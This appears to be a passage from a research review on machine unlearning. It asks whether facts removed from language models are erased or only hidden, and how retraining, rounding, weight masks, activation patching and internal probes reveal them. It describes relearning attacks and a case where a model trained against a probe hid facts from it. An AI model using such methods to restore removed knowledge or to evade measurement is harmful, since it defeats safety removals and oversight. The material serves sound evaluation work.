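Later work shows that recovery depends heavily on the form of the retraining material. Yoon and colleagues removed ten invented authors from a model, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The first had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second had questions about different authors' full names, in the same form as the test. The second set consistently brought back more of the removed names. With one model, it restored names after a few steps, while the first set recovered nothing even after many.

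The full names in the test never appeared in the second set, so the model must still have stored them. But the experiment mainly shows recovery under a familiar sentence pattern, and that pattern may be what the suppression blocked. To avoid missing hidden facts, an experimenter should therefore include retraining questions of the same form as the test. The test should also include questions in other forms, to see how far the recovery extends. Yoon and colleagues also tested the model at every step, because recovery could peak and then decline.

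Retraining a model on a few removed facts can bring back many others. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed real facts about celebrities from models, then retrained the models on 10% of those facts. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy on the other removed facts rose from 0% to 68.4% when the removal method was gradient ascent, and to 18.3% when it was negative preference optimization. The test used only facts the model had answered wrongly, and each question had three options, so a model that began to guess again could get about a third right. Only the 68.4% is above that level, so only that result is clear evidence that facts had been hidden.

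The same problem affects their most alarming result. Training on 1,000 unrelated instructions raised accuracy to between 13% and 33% in the Llama models, a range that guessing could explain. Only one result was far above that range, 63.6% for a Qwen model after gradient ascent.

Instead of a list of facts, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses paragraphs about a removed concept that leave out direct answers to the test questions. For two removal methods, accuracy stopped rising after two passes through the paragraphs. Paragraphs are easier to write than independent facts, but they can contain clues to the answers, so it is more important to retrain a model that never learned the concept.

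If retraining recovers nothing, the model may simply be broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU models recovered about 27 percentage points of accuracy after retraining, while some others recovered little because their general behavior had already collapsed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the gain also depends on accuracy before retraining, so it compares methods at points where they had suppressed the facts equally well, then measures accuracy after retraining.

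Further training can fail to reveal a hidden fact even in a healthy model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the probability of the suppressed secret stayed below 0.0026 through fifty steps of training that did not include it, yet a classifier reading the model's activations could still identify the secret perfectly. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss facts that are hidden separately in different parts of the network, because recovering some of them would not help recover the others.

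### Recovery without retraining

Researchers can also try to bring facts back without any new training data. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues applied three such methods to models from which they had removed real facts or the content of the Harry Potter books. They chose each word at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely word, repeated the question's key words, or rounded the weights to lower precision. Unlearning often changes each weight so little that rounding can undo the change.

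The questions were either direct or one of six kinds that need several steps. For example, instead of naming a person's country of citizenship directly, the model might have to name that country's continent or rule out other possibilities. The table gives the share of successfully suppressed answers that each method recovered in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Removal method | Random sampling: direct / multi-step | Rounding: direct / multi-step | Repeated key words: direct / multi-step |
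|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% / 56.3% | 85.7% / 88.5% | 51.9% / 62.5% |
| Negative preference optimization | 49.2% / 59.1% | 82.3% / 81.8% | 30.9% / 34.0% |
| RMU | 73.5% / 76.3% | 59.2% / 76.3% | 59.2% / 59.6% |

Across three models, six removal methods and three recovery methods, multi-step questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly blocks direct routes to a fact. That may be true, but multi-step questions can also be easier to guess. There are far fewer continents than countries, and a model can guess Europe from a French-sounding name alone. Without results from a model never trained on the facts, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from guessing.

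Recovery by rounding is stronger evidence that a fact was hidden rather than erased, because rounding adds no information about the answers. It doesn't work on every model, though. In the largest model tested, rounding recovered about 86% of answers to multi-step questions after suppression by gradient ascent, but only 1% after suppression by another method. A suppression experiment should therefore use several recovery methods and both direct and multi-step questions.

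### Units that block the answer

To find out how a model hides a fact, researchers have to look inside it. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each unit, a single number in a layer's output, pushes the model towards or away from the removed answer:

influence = value of the unit × change in p(answer) for a small increase in that value

A positive influence makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table uses made-up totals to show two ways a model could lose the same answer.

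| | Push towards the answer | Push against the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Fact erased | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Fact hidden | +10 | −10 | 0 |

In most of the models that Yang and colleagues examined, suppression of the answer had increased more than support for it had decreased. The usual removal methods had apparently trained some units to block the answer while leaving much of the original support in place. If later training weakens these units, the answer can come back.

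The influence figures are estimates from small changes, so they don't prove what would happen if someone switched a unit off. A second result makes blocking more plausible. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into words and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. With no information about the right answer, accuracy should be about 50%. After gradient ascent combined with training on facts to keep, accuracy was only about 20% in layers 18 to 27. It could not be so far below chance unless the model still contained some information about the right answer.

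Yang and colleagues then changed the training to penalise increases in the push against the answer. After retraining on 10% of the removed celebrity facts, the Llama model correctly gave 14.8% of the rest, compared with 48.1% when the same removal method was used without the penalty. In the test on invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose to 31.8% after retraining, compared with 45.4% without the penalty. The smaller gap in this test suggests that the penalty reduces hiding but may not prevent it.

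### Masks that undo an edit

Direct edits to the weights can hide a fact in a similar way. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used the editing methods ROME and MEMIT to replace true facts, for example by making a model output that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then looked for a set of weights that all such edits depended on.

They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight in an edited matrix:

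masked weights = edited weights × mask, entry by entry

The researchers trained the mask on 3,000 edits to make the original answer more likely than the new one, while deleting few weights and leaving the model's other behavior unchanged. They then applied it to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. Before masking, the original answer was more likely than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. After masking, it was more likely in 68 to 82%, depending on the model and editing method. The mask deleted between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer.

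The mask was never trained on these original answers, so the model must still have stored most of them. Preferring one answer over another is a fairly easy test to pass, but the model's top prediction also matched its prediction from before the edit in 60 to 78% of cases. Both sets of edits covered the same ten relations, so the result may not extend to other kinds of fact.

Holmov and colleagues suggest that an edit writes an exaggerated signal into one layer, and later layers attend to it so strongly that the original fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the signal at the edited layer was about 35 times stronger than normal. When they made new edits with the mask on, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on the weights that the mask deletes.

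This is good evidence that an edit can hide the true fact it replaces. It is weaker evidence about suppression by ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer, whereas these edits leave most of the network unchanged. It also concerns facts from pretraining, which may be stored more widely than an invented fact taught recently.

### Moving activations between models

Another method tests whether the activations of the suppressed model still carry the fact. Self-patching moves a state between layers of one model. Lee and colleagues instead moved states between models, in two steps:

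1. Run a model that knows the fact and replace its state at one layer with the state from a model that never learned it. Record how far the answer's log-probability falls.
2. Repeat this with the state from the suppressed model, and divide the second fall by the first.

If the first fall is 4 nats and the second is 1, the result is 0.25, so most of the fact is still present at that layer. A result of 1 means the suppressed model's state is as uninformative as the never-taught model's. The average result over the layers that carry the fact separated taught from untaught models better than the other 19 measures, with a score of 0.971. It was about 0.15 for models that had missed a tenth of the facts in training and close to 0.5 for those that had missed half.

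*TULIP* (2026) points out that if the model receiving a patch has already learned the fact, its later layers may supply the answer even when the inserted state does not contain it. The first step above partly controls for this, because the receiver has the same help from its later layers in both runs. A stricter test would use a receiver that never learned the fact.

### How far internal measures can be trusted

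Models that appear to have forgotten a fact often still contain internal traces of it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 published models that had been trained to forget invented authors. For questions on which a model did not give the author's name, they used the Jacobian lens to look for the name among the words suggested by the middle layers. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model that had never learned about the authors. This was true of every model trained with the ordinary loss to answer "I don't know", and of 87% of those trained to answer that way through direct preference optimization.

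To test whether these traces mattered, Song and colleagues retrained some of the models on facts about some of the removed authors and tested them on the others. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never been taught the facts, and subtracted its gains. Models with more traces tended to recover more facts (a correlation of 0.35) and to need fewer steps to do so (−0.70). But the traces predicted which individual facts would return almost exactly at chance, with a score of 0.504. The lens can therefore suggest that a model still holds some removed facts, but it can't show that a particular fact, such as Zorvathine's melting, is among them.

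The trace score also stopped being a reliable guide to whether facts had been erased once the model was trained to lower it. Penalising the traces lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The model had learned to store the facts in a way the lens didn't detect. An experimenter should keep at least one internal measure out of training and compare it with the share of facts that return after retraining.

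Failing to find a fact inside a model is also weak evidence that the fact was erased. Deeb and Roger note that classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models do poorly, although people can still extract the removed knowledge with carefully written prompts. A stronger case for erasure requires different kinds of test to agree. When Song and colleagues retrained models, those with deep removal according to the patching method recovered 0 to 2.5% of the removed facts, while those with shallow removal recovered about 70 to 80%.

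### Reading the results together

In this table, the control is a model that never learned the fact but had the same later training, including any suppression.

| Pattern of results | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|
| The trained sentence is more likely than in the control, but the answer has no advantage in other wordings | A trace of the wording remains |
| The right answer beats wrong ones in new wordings, and only for the right name, but the model never gives it | The link remains, too weak or too blocked to reach the answer |
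| The model relearns the fact faster than a new one, but no faster than a fact whose name and answer it met separately | The model is familiar with the words |
| The model relearns the fact faster than a matched fact it never learned | The link left something in the weights, which may not be enough for an answer |
| Retraining on other facts brings the answer back, but does not help the control | The fact was hidden |
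| The same retraining helps the control just as much | The retraining taught the facts, or made them easier to guess |
| The activations favor wrong answers more often than chance | The model is probably blocking a fact it still stores |
| An internal measure finds nothing, but retraining on other facts brings the answer back | The fact was hidden where the measure did not detect it |
| Nothing brings the answer back, and the model also fails on unrelated questions | The model is damaged, and the test is inconclusive |
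| Nothing brings the answer back in a healthy model, every measure matches the control, and the same tests do find facts that the experimenter has deliberately hidden | The fact is probably erased |
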